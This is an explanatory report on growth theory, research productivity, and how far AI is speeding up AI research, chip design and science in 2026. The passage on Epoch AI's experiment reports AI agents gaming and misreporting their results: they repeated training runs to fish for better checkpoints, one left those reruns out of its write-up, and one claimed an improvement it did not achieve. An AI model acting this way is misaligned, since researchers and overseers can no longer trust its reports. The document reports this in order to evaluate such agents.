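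### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

The economist Thomas Philippon argues that productivity growth was never exponential to begin with. In the usual model, total factor productivity rises by a constant percentage each year. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, found that it rises by a constant amount:

productivity in τ years = productivity now + b · τ

Suppose productivity starts at 100 and rises by 2 points a year. Growth is 2% at first, but after 50 years productivity is 200 and the same 2 points are only 1%. After a century productivity is 300 and growth is 0.67%. If productivity instead grew at a constant 2%, it would reach 269 after 50 years and 724 after a century.

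He tested the two models by fitting them to the first half of the American data and extending them into the second. *Here's the Secret Ingredient in Economic Growth*, a newspaper column about the paper, describes the result: an exponential curve fitted to 1947 to 1983 matches 1983 to 2019 very poorly, while a straight line matches closely. *Is Growth Additive?*, by Callum Jones (not the Chad Jones of the models described earlier), López-Salido and Philippon, extended the work. It began with a statistical test that treated the additive model as unlikely, but the American data still favoured that model. Productivity data from other countries and professional forecasters' predictions fitted it too.

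NYU Stern's *How Should We Assess Economic Growth?* sums up Philippon's view: "New ideas add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it." If he is right, the fall in the percentage growth rate since the 1970s doesn't show that people have become less inventive. His view also counts against the convergence thesis, which needs existing technology to make the next gain larger. In the one-technology model, β is 1 if a constant number of researchers produces the same absolute gain each year. Since the number of researchers has grown a great deal, β must be above 1, so new ideas have become harder to find faster than the additive model alone suggests.

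When productivity grows additively, incomes grow faster than additively, because productivity gains also lead people to invest in more capital, which raises output further. If capital earns a third of income, doubling total factor productivity eventually multiplies output per worker by 2^1.5, or about 2.8. Standards of living can therefore rise by larger amounts each year while their percentage growth falls.

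Several objections limit what follows from the finding. As *Is growth linear not exponential*, a reply to the paper, points out, total factor productivity is the part of output that capital and labour don't explain, so errors in the figures for output, capital or labour can change the shape of the trend. The American record is also short, and it fits both a straight line and exponential growth whose rate changes occasionally, as in the slowdown, speed-up and second slowdown that Fernald and Piga describe. An additive model needs fewer assumptions, which is a good reason to prefer it for forecasts, but it may still miss the causes of growth over those 70 years.

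Using the longest series, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that the amount added to productivity each year stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Steam began to add noticeably to British growth in about 1830, and the step around 1930 came a decade after electric motors had spread through American factories. The paper found no step for computers. General-purpose technologies may therefore permanently raise the amount added each year, after which productivity grows in a straight line until another arrives. Over three centuries, a line that steepens at each step can look exponential or even faster. The gap between steps shrank from 180 years to 100, but three steps are too few to show whether each one makes the next come sooner. If AI brings a fourth step, the additive model can't predict its size, because it treats each step as an event that the earlier ones did not cause.

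## Why more possible combinations have not brought faster growth

The additive model does not explain where new technologies come from. Many economists think they come from combining older ones, in which case every invention makes further inventions possible. Ten components can form 45 pairs and 100 components can form 4,950, so ten times the components give 110 times the pairs. Inventors can also combine more than two components at once. If a product can include or leave out each component, ten components allow about 1,000 products and twenty allow about a million.

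Most technologies with good cost records have improved at roughly constant rates, and American productivity growth has slowed since the 1950s. If new technologies come from combining existing ones, progress should have accelerated, even if no single spillover is strong. Economists have two main explanations for why it hasn't. One is that nobody has the resources to try most combinations, and the other is that very few combinations are better than what people already use.

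### Too many ideas to test

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to plant breeding, in which breeders cross existing varieties to get new ones. He argued that possible ideas are abundant, and that growth depends in the end on how many of them people can turn into something usable. In simple form, the model is

new ideas = p × pairs tested

where p is the share of pairs that work. Researchers test every untried pair if they can afford to, and otherwise as many as their budget allows.

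*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on models of this kind, gives an example that starts with 100 ideas. Testing a pair of ideas costs $1 million and 1% of pairs work, so the first round adds 49 ideas. There are then 149 ideas and 6,076 untried pairs, and the process repeats.

| Round | Ideas at the start | Untried pairs | Cost of testing them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | $5 billion |
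| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | $6 billion |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | $11 billion |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | $28 billion |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | $128 billion |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.6 million | $1.6 trillion |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million | $153 trillion |

The US economy produced about $21 trillion in 2020. The sixth round would cost less than a tenth of that, but the seventh would cost seven times the full $21 trillion. From then on, the number of untried pairs no longer matters, and the supply of new ideas grows only as fast as research budgets do. New ideas raise incomes, and people spend part of the extra income on more research, so growth settles at a constant percentage rate.

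This result depends on p staying constant. If complicated inventions are harder to combine, p falls and growth can stop. If researchers get better at picking promising pairs, perhaps with the help of AI, p rises and growth can become explosive. The model does not determine which will happen.

### Good combinations are rare

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) treats the quality of combinations as the limit on growth. In his model, each combination of ingredients is a recipe whose productivity is a random draw, and people use only the best recipe they have found. Most recipes are useless, like the economist George Akerlof's example of chicken ice cream.

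As people try more recipes, it gets harder to beat the best one. Suppose productivity follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Half of all recipes are better than 0 and about one in six is better than 1, but it takes more than three million tries on average to find one better than 5. For this and many similar distributions, the best of K recipes is roughly proportional to

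(log K)^(1/h)

where h measures how quickly good recipes become rare (Jones writes it as β). It is 2 for the normal distribution and 1 for the exponential, in which very good recipes are less rare. With N ingredients, K is 2^N, so log K is proportional to N. The explosion in the number of recipes and the logarithm cancel out, which leaves

productivity growth = growth in the number of ingredients / h

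If h is 1, going from 20 ingredients to 40 raises the number of possible recipes from about a million to about a trillion but makes the best one only twice as good. In the simplest version of the model, the number of ingredients eventually grows at the same rate, n, as the number of researchers. Productivity then grows at rate n/h, the same formula as for a single technology with diminishing returns, with h in place of β.

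The result depends heavily on how productivity is distributed across recipes. If good recipes are somewhat more common, as in a lognormal distribution, the growth rate keeps rising. If they are much rarer, productivity rises by a constant amount each year, as Philippon found in American data. Nobody can observe the productivity of untried recipes, so the main reason to believe in the distributions that produce steady growth is that growth has been steady.

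Jones does offer one independent test of his model, comparing it with an older one by Samuel Kortum. In Kortum's model, good recipes are more common and each improvement is large, so a constant number of valuable ideas each year is enough for steady growth. In Jones's model, improvements are small and their number has to keep rising. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which seemed to favour Kortum. But between 1950 and 1990, patenting grew in 121 of 129 technology classes, by an average of 3.6% a year. Scientific publications have also grown by 3% to 4% a year since 1970. This growth in patents and papers favours Jones, though it need not mean that the number of valuable ideas has grown.

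The two explanations imply very different gains from cheaper research. In Weitzman's model, a research sector that runs ten times as many tests finds ten times as many new ideas. In Jones's model, with h equal to 1, going from a million tries to ten million improves the best recipe by only a sixth.

They also differ on the cost of evaluating each recipe. Jones's researchers look through a rapidly growing number of recipes without paying for each one. If they had to pay, growth would slow down, because budgets grow exponentially at best and the number of recipes grows faster. Jones replies that people can dismiss bad ideas at a glance, much as chess grandmasters find a good move without checking every alternative. That ability probably has limits, since just 266 ideas allow about as many combinations as there are atoms in the observable universe. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, whose model *Taking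 a stab at some psychohistory* also covers, argue that even a superintelligent AI would eventually face too many combinations to search well. They still expect AI to help researchers find useful knowledge that others already have.

### How inventors recombine

The US patent office labels each patent with one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015), in *Invention as a combinatorial process*, treated these codes as components and studied patents from 1790 to 2010. Of these patents, 77% had at least two codes. In the nineteenth century, nearly half of patents had only one, compared with about 12% recently.

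New codes became much rarer after about 1870, but new combinations of codes did not. Throughout the two centuries, about 60% of patents had a set of codes that no earlier patent had used. Inventors have not run out of possible combinations, since today's roughly 161,000 codes could form about 13 billion pairs, more than 1,000 for every patent the office has ever granted. But the growing number of possibilities has not raised the share of patents with new combinations.

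Inventors could still be running out of *useful* combinations, which the study could not test because patent codes do not measure quality. *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009* (Clancy 2018) found signs of this. Patents have made fewer and fewer new connections between technologies since the 1950s, and the number of new patents that each patent prompts has fallen since the 1940s. Its estimates suggest that inventors exhaust a field unless someone keeps discovering new connections to build on.

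The two studies seem to disagree about novelty, possibly because they count different things. A patent's three codes can form a new set even if inventors have already paired each code with the other two. As patents gain more codes, new sets become easier to form from familiar pairs.

Inventors are also less likely to combine technologies from different fields than they were in the decades after the Second World War. Youn and colleagues called a combination narrow if all its codes came from the same broad class. About half of combinations were narrow before 1930, about 30% in the decades after the war, and about half again by 2010. If technologies were increasingly converging, we would expect the share to have kept falling. Patenting practice may explain part of the rise, since firms have more reason to patent small variations now that patents are easier to get.

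Using data on 1.6 million patents, Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues found in *Inventing modern invention* that new combinations surged between 1920 and 1950, as invention became a profession. They argue that as the number of possible combinations grows, they become harder to search and take longer to learn, which gives teams of specialists an advantage. A greater capacity to search explains the surge more easily than a sudden increase in the number of components would.

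Drugs allow a cleaner test than patent codes, because chemists can break each molecule into standard parts called functional groups. *Innovation through Recombination* (Teng 2025) analyzes anti-allergic drugs this way, including many that never reached the market. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs combined known groups in a new way and only 13% introduced a new group, a share that fell over time. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new group raised the company's stock price more and received more patent citations. In a model fitted to these data, removing recombination would cut growth by 80% at first and eventually to zero. Recombination sustains growth in this model but does not speed it up.

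Old components could also stop being useful. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014) analyses models in which inventions combine and age. In these models, if inventions become obsolete after a typical lifetime, their number never explodes and the rate of invention levels off. The evidence on ageing depends on what we count as a component. Youn and colleagues found that inventors had used 89% of all technology codes since 2000, so broad technical categories hardly age. But Liu and Ma found that the effect of an upstream patent halves in about four years.

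### How much research steady growth takes

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested whether progress has become harder by comparing gains with the research behind them in chips, farming, medicine and the US economy as a whole. They measured research effort as research spending divided by the wage of highly skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Research productivity is the percentage growth of a technology per researcher. If a technology grows by 2% with 100 researchers and still by 2% with 200, research productivity has halved.

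Chips are the best-known case. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Crops and drugs show a similar pattern. Research on better corn seed grew about 23-fold between 1969 and 2009, but yields did not rise any faster. Research effort on new drugs grew about ninefold between 1970 and 2015, while the number approved each year less than doubled. In the economy as a whole, research effort has grown about 23-fold since the 1930s, and productivity growth is lower than it was then.

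The equation for a single technology lets us estimate β from these figures. In that equation, research productivity is δ/A^β, so it falls at β times the technology's growth rate. Chip research productivity fell by 6.8% a year while chip density grew by 35%, so β is 6.8/35, or about 0.2.

| | Yearly fall in research productivity | Years for it to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 6.8% | 10 | 0.2 |
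| US farming | 3.7% | 19 | 2.2 |
| New drugs | 3.5% | 20 | not estimated |
| Whole US economy | 5.1% | 14 | 3.1 |

Research productivity fell fastest in chips, yet chips have by far the lowest β because chips also improved so much over the same period. Each time chip density doubles, chipmakers need about 15% more researchers (2^0.2 is 1.15) to maintain the same percentage growth, while the whole economy needs more than eight times as many each time its productivity doubles. If β were 1 for chips, research effort would have had to grow more than three million-fold since 1971 instead of 18-fold. These values of β imply returns to research, r, of about 5 for chips and a third for the economy, and models of AI takeoff draw on estimates like these.

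### Spillovers are already in the numbers

Bloom and colleagues' estimates include the help that each field receives from others. Chip designers used faster computers, better lasers and purer chemicals, and the 18-fold rise in researchers was still necessary. The β of 0.2 therefore reflects the difficulty that remains after spillovers have offset part of it.

The two-field model shows how far help from other fields could lower the measured β. Suppose design software improves by 30% a year and each 1% improvement makes chip researchers 0.5% more productive. The software then offsets 15 points of rising difficulty a year, and extra researchers offset another 6.8. Since density grows by 35% a year, the true β for chips is (15 + 6.8)/35, or 0.62, three times the measured one. If software improvement slowed to 10% a year, growth in chip density would eventually fall to 19%. The software figures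 are invented, but in general the measured β is too low for fields that get a lot of help from faster-moving ones.

Economy-wide growth already includes the effects of most spillovers between fields. If these spillovers were strong enough to pass the threshold for explosive growth, growth would have risen even with a constant number of researchers. Instead, it fell while the number of researchers grew 23-fold. This is the strongest evidence against the version of the convergence thesis in which technologies accelerate one another without end. It also suggests that spillovers have mostly helped to offset the rising difficulty of making progress, which might have been much slower without them.

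The evidence does not rule out the narrower loop between AI and chips, because that loop's effect could be too small to show up in total growth. The evidence also comes from a period when people did nearly all the research.

### Disputes about the measurements

Some critics object to measuring progress in percentages. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* points out that chips have become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s. Doubling density now adds far more transistors than it did then, so it naturally takes more people. This is a fair objection to the phrase "harder to find", but the convergence thesis is about percentage growth, so it matters that steady percentage growth needs ever more researchers.

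Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, criticize Bloom and colleagues for dividing each year's growth by the number of researchers that year, although research takes years to raise productivity and its effects eventually fade. Alston and Pardey agree that research effort in American farming has grown much faster than productivity.

The delay between research and its results cannot alone explain the fall in research productivity. If the number of researchers grows by 7% a year and their work takes ten years to produce results, dividing by today's researchers understates research productivity by about half every year, so the measured rate of decline is still right. The need to maintain old gains is a more serious complication. When pests adapt to a resistant crop, for example, some researchers have to work just to keep yields where they are. Part of the fall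 in research productivity may come from growth in this kind of work.

How researchers are counted matters less than one might expect. The blog Nintil replaced skilled wages with consumer prices and got the same result. It also cites a study by Böing and Hünermund that applied the method outside the United States and again found falling research productivity. Clancy's review of the debate, *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, found considerable agreement about the data but much less about how to interpret them.

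Uncounted research is harder to correct for. A modern machine for printing chip patterns weighs 180 tons and combines parts from 5,000 suppliers, according to Jones, and few of those suppliers would call themselves chip companies. If their research grew faster than the chipmakers' own, the true β for chips is above 0.2. But chipmakers also work on speed, power use and design, which transistor density does not fully capture. If those goals have taken a growing share of their budgets, research effort on density has grown less than measured, and β is lower.

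Measuring ideas by patents gives a different result. Fort and colleagues followed the patents of all US firms for 45 years (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas*, 2026). Patents per unit of research spending have gone up, and firms whose patenting grows faster have consistently had faster productivity growth. But the growth that firms achieve at a given level of patenting has fallen.

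That may be why patents and productivity lead to such different estimates. Pichler and colleagues' patent network implied diminishing returns of only 0.06 to 0.15, compared with 3.1 for economy-wide productivity. Shared booms probably made the patent figure too low, but the gap could be real. If firms patent smaller ideas or have more trouble turning them into products, the economy can produce patents more easily while its output grows more slowly.

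### When science and craft began to help each other

The best historical case of a feedback loop starting comes from eighteenth-century England. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that sustained growth began when science and technique started to improve each other. Julius Koschnick tested this in *Did a feedback mechanism between propositional and prescriptive knowledge create modern growth?*, using about 300,000 English book titles and short patent descriptions from 1600 to 1800. Book titles at the time averaged 55 words and worked as short summaries.

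Koschnick used a language model trained on historical English to measure how similar the texts were to each other. A text counts as innovative if it resembles the next 20 years of work in its field more than it resembles the field's earlier work. It counts as having received a spillover from science if it is closer to recent scientific work than similar earlier texts in its own field were. He tested whether, within the same field and year, texts that received more spillover were more innovative.

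Before 1720, craft texts that drew more on science were less innovative. Bad theory can do harm. For example, the belief that nature abhors a vacuum implied that a suction pump could raise water to any height, when the limit is about 10 metres. From 1740 the link was positive, as was the link from craft to science. In 1760–1779, doubling the spillover from science was associated with 10.6% more innovation in craft, and doubling the spillover from craft with 8.3% more innovation in science.

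The waterwheel is a good example of this exchange. Mathematicians such as Euler and Bernoulli studied it, and engineers such as John Smeaton tested their predictions with models and careful measurement. The early theories were usually wrong, but engineers used them to decide what to measure, and the results improved the theory. Traditional wheels captured 30% to 40% of the water's energy, and improved designs reached 60% to 80%.

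Changes in vocabulary could have produced the pattern, so Koschnick repeated the analysis for 44 other subjects, including poetry and law. None had as strong a link with innovation in 1760–1779. The result also held after an AI model rewrote the titles in a plainer style. However, the measure of innovation is crude, and its correlation with the citations that patents later received is only 0.02 for 1720–1799. The links also do not prove that spillovers caused the innovation.

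The study also offers evidence on what started the loop. A paper by Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues, described in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, suggests that once people had enough things to combine, random tinkering would eventually have led to an industrial revolution somewhere. Koschnick's results give a larger role to the people who carried ideas between science and the crafts. In 1740–1779, craft texts by fellows of the Royal Society, England's leading scientific body, drew about 9% more on science than other craft texts, and those by members of the Society of Arts, which promoted useful knowledge, drew 13% more. That fits Weitzman's view that the capacity to develop ideas matters more than their number.

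Mokyr's loop is positive if each kind of knowledge makes work on the other more productive, but explosive growth requires much stronger feedback than that. English growth after 1760 is consistent with a loop below the threshold for explosive growth, since patents and output began to grow steadily after centuries in which bursts of invention had died out.

### AI and the distance between ideas

AI could help researchers combine ideas too distant for any one specialist to connect. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) models how firms would use that ability. Each firm chooses how distant the ideas it tries to combine are. More distant combinations fail more often but bring larger gains when they work. A successful firm earns monopoly profits until a rival's innovation replaces its own.

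In the model, AI does a share of the research tasks. This makes all combinations easier to develop, especially distant ones, but it also helps every rival, so each monopoly ends sooner. When AI does few of the tasks, firms use it to try more distant combinations. Under some conditions, once AI does more than a certain share, the threat from rivals has the larger effect, and firms turn to safer, smaller improvements that they can finish quickly.

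Knowledge may still grow faster after that point, because innovations arrive more often. But if firms shift to nearby ideas quickly enough, growth rises at first and then slows as automation continues. Bazzichi and colleagues also find that firms may aim for less distant combinations than would be best for society, because part of the benefit of a distant combination goes to researchers who build on it later. Their results come from theory and simulation, and the model takes the share of automated tasks as given, so it leaves out the feedback loop in which better AI automates more of the research that improves AI.

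## How much AI has sped up research, in AI and in other fields

Economists who model automated research have to assume what share of the work AI does, but AI companies have begun to measure it. Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. It also reports that in August, AI did 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures as signs that AI is quickly taking over AI research, but neither measures how much faster the research goes.

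### What AI agents can do in AI research

OpenAI tracks how often its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps such as writing code, running it and fixing the errors, finish the work its researchers give them. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

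Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed between March and October. For example, if agents succeeded at 79% of easier tasks and 25% of harder ones in both months, increasing the share of easier tasks from 10% to 40% would raise the overall success rate from 30% to 47%.

Even a real rise in agents' success rate saves less time than it seems to, because people have to check the results. Suppose ten tasks would each take a researcher three hours, or 30 hours in all. If agents complete 46% of them, and the researcher spends half an hour checking each result and redoes the failures, the total is 21.2 hours, with 5 spent checking and 16.2 redoing failed tasks. The researcher is 1.4 times as fast. At a 23% success rate, the total is 28.1 hours, and the researcher is only 7% faster. If checking takes an hour and a half per task,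 delegating at a 46% success rate is slower than doing everything by hand.

The rest of the project may not speed up at all. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026 edition) warns that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. High-level planning was still a minimal part of agents' work, and over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

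Other figures measure how much AI researchers use. In October, agents at OpenAI worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for each researcher each day, an elevenfold increase, and the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. A survey of 101 people there is more revealing. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months' access to the best agents. If 60 people with agents can do the work of 100 without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. But the respondents were giving opinions about a hypothetical trade, and people tend to be poor judges of their own productivity.

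The Rundown AI also reports that OpenAI's staff complained about the agents' research judgment. The staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the interviewers asked about, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The research group Epoch AI directly tested whether agents can invent something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the experiment, which gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 hours of AI chip time each to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing one. Human researchers had recently published one that did, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, but neither AI had seen the paper.

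Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after adjusting for the fact that it made training slower. Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although Fable 5 reported one in its write-up. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would raise their best score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. A person would therefore have to check everything the agents reported.

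Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training did better but still fell short of the original result, as did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. So agents struggle to carry out an idea even when they don't have to think of it. The test was hard, since many human projects would also have failed to match a successful published paper, and it covered only one technique.

Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, the best models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A month later, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model, including the two newest, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

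### Whether AI itself is improving faster

Agents could fail at most whole projects and still speed up research by doing many small parts of it, so we need to measure the pace of progress itself to find out whether they do. The best attempt is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

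METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

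The speed-up need not be due to AI, though METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, and says that other factors probably contributed more in late 2025. If the 80% guess is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase at Anthropic and has made progress there about 1.7 times as fast. The same calculation with the all-developer figure of 1.4 gives about 1.3.

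The 80% is a judgment, since nobody ran a comparison in which part of Anthropic worked without AI. Other developers are a poor control group because they use AI too. Readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

Anthropic's estimates are close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had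 already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

If the pace rises to 1.9 times its old level and stays there, that is a growth spillover larger than any found in the patent or cost data for other fields, though those data cover far longer periods. One year of data can't show whether the pace will keep rising, because progress speeds up at first in feedback loops both above and below the threshold for explosive growth.

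The measurement also covers only well-specified tasks, which benchmarks can grade. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

### How strong the loop is

Economists have also tried to estimate the strength of the loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat it as a product of three strengths:

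- the percentage by which AI algorithms become more efficient for each 1% of extra research effort
- the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI
- the extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms

If the product exceeds 1, progress keeps speeding up even if the numbers of people and chips stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this requires each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate the actual gain since coding agents appeared at about 9%, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them.

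That puts the loop at roughly 0.6 of the strength needed for explosive growth. In the formula for steady growth, a loop of that strength eventually makes growth 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5, times as fast as it would be without the loop. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and see evidence that the 9% has been rising. The calculation also shares a weakness with the OpenAI survey, because both depend on what engineers say about their own productivity.

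Progress could also speed up for a while and then stall. If training a model involves two steps and AI is good at improving only one of them, the other becomes a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making finished models run faster, and less where it takes many, such as redesigning a model's basic structure. Some of the easier improvements are also limited in size. If software uses 50% of a chip's capacity, better code can at most double its speed. In its first year, such a spurt would look much like METR's result.

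Computing could be the bottleneck. Researchers at OpenAI ran a record number of experiments each in August 2026, but the company's supply of chips had also grown greatly. That month, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure systems, and the computing devoted to one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers used the freed chips for experiments on other models, which made up about 85% of the fall. They evidently already had experiments waiting for chips. An agent that thinks of more experiments speeds up progress only if the new ones are better than those already waiting.

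### Chip design

Google has used AI to lay out its chips for several generations, and since early 2025 OpenAI has used its own models to help design Jalapeño, its first chip for running AI. The fullest press account of the results, *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the models redesigned the circuits that add and multiply numbers. One new multiplier takes up about 15% less area and finishes in one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI estimates that together the changes cut the logic area of the chip's vector units by about 13% and of its matrix units by about 10%. These units do most of the arithmetic in AI. Engineers confirmed the improvements when they tested the finished silicon.

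OpenAI's models also rewrote parts of the next flagship graphics chip from AMD, a large chipmaker. The most improved of several blocks gained 14% on a combined measure of power, performance and area, though the headline of Ferreira (2026), *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, presents this as a gain for the whole design. Gains in AMD's next flagship processor were below 10%. AMD has already included some of the changes in chips it sent for manufacturing.

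OpenAI says the work on the graphics chip took under five months, when it usually takes about a year, which makes design at least 2.4 times as fast. The speedup for the whole chip is smaller. If design usually takes 18 months, and manufacturing and testing still take another 6, the total falls from 24 months to 13.5, which is about 1.8 times as fast. Similarly, Roach (2026), in *‘This is how AI should be used’*, reports that Jalapeño took half the typical development time. But the comparison is with the industry's usual schedule, and nobody has shown how long the same team would have taken without AI.

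The gain in the chips has been modest so far. If vector and matrix units take up half of Jalapeño's area, the savings shrink the chip by about 6%. Chips have become 35% denser each year since the early 1970s, so that is worth between two and three months of ordinary progress. AI companies gain far more by buying more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock grows 3.3-fold a year, so a 6% gain equals about 18 days of purchases.

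All the OpenAI and AMD figures come from companies that sell the products. Like AlphaEvolve's saving in training time, the gains so far are a level spillover, meaning a one-time gain. Similar savings may be hard to find in each new generation, because an adder whose area has already been cut by 15% has less room for further cuts.

### Other sciences

AI has produced mathematical results that people had failed to find. In October 2026, OpenAI published an internal model's solutions to long-standing open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, with computer-checkable versions of many of the proofs. The solutions also created more work for human checkers. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts after a sign error undermined an argument, and revised fourteen others.

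Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a formal proof in minutes, without any laboratory experiments. Chan and colleagues point out that progress in biology may depend on feedback that is slower, noisier and more expensive. For example, AI can help design a vaccine, but people still have to manufacture it and give it to patients one at a time.

For science in general, most of the new evidence is about how researchers use AI, and much of it comes from OpenAI. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. Scientists asked for corrections, checks or clarification after about a third of their requests, and more often when the task needed more expertise.

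Faster reading and writing may do little to speed up discovery if experiments remain the bottleneck, as Liao and colleagues acknowledge. If a scientist spends 30% of the week reading and writing and AI halves that time, the scientist becomes only 1.18 times as fast.

The scientists themselves believe the gain is much larger. In a survey after the summer pilot, they estimated that the same work at the same quality would have taken nearly twice as long without AI, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026). Of 250 respondents, 97.6% expected AI to bring forward an important discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) notes that the question was about an imagined discovery that would take ten years without AI, so the answers are forecasts. The respondents had also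 chosen to join a programme for using ChatGPT, so they are probably more enthusiastic about AI than most scientists. OpenAI's earlier collection of cases in which GPT-5 helped researchers has a similar problem, since OpenAI picked the examples and says they are not a systematic sample.

AI may also change which questions scientists study. Liao and colleagues found that scientists exploring new directions often asked AI to propose what to investigate. Once they had a specific question, they usually supplied the idea themselves and asked AI to evaluate or refine it. If thousands of scientists ask the same few models for topics, they could end up working on similar ones, and later research would have fewer different ideas to combine. The study recorded requests, so it can't show whether the range of topics has narrowed.

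These studies bear on whether AI is a general-purpose technology like steam or electricity. Scientists in all seven fields that Liao and colleagues studied use AI, and its abilities are improving quickly. To show that it also leads its users to invent more, we would need evidence of additional inventions outside AI. Patents are the usual evidence, but patent offices generally publish applications about 18 months after filing, so most inventions that people made with the help of 2026's models are not yet public.

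### What comes back to AI

The broad convergence thesis also requires progress in other fields to speed up AI, which it can do mainly through cheaper chips, more electricity, new data and better mathematics. Chips are the only one of these routes with figures on both how AI speeds up the field and how the field speeds up AI, and those figures are partial. AI has improved some circuits, and more computing clearly helps AI, but chips improved quickly before AI helped to design them. Measuring this feedback loop would require chipmakers to report how much of each generation's gain came from changes that AI proposed, and each round of the loop takes years.

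More capable AI also brings in revenue, which pays for chips and data that make the next AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening inside AI companies. The feedback loop depends on customers paying more each year, but it would work even if no other science advanced.

None of the studies above measures whether AI-assisted progress in biology, materials or energy has sped up AI. Software research is different because its results are used directly in the next model.

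| Link | Best measurement so far | One-way or returning |
|---|---|---|
| AI to AI software | Anthropic's models improve 1.9 times as fast as before on well-specified tasks, perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI (METR) | Returning, at about 0.6 of the strength needed for lasting acceleration (Cunningham and colleagues) |
| AI to chip design | Logic area 10–13% smaller in the main computing units of one chip; up to 14% better blocks in another (凤凰网) | Returning, but slowly and by an unmeasured amount |
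| AI to other sciences | New proofs in mathematics; elsewhere, scientists' own estimate that work would take nearly twice as long without AI (EconoTimes) | One-way in the data so far |
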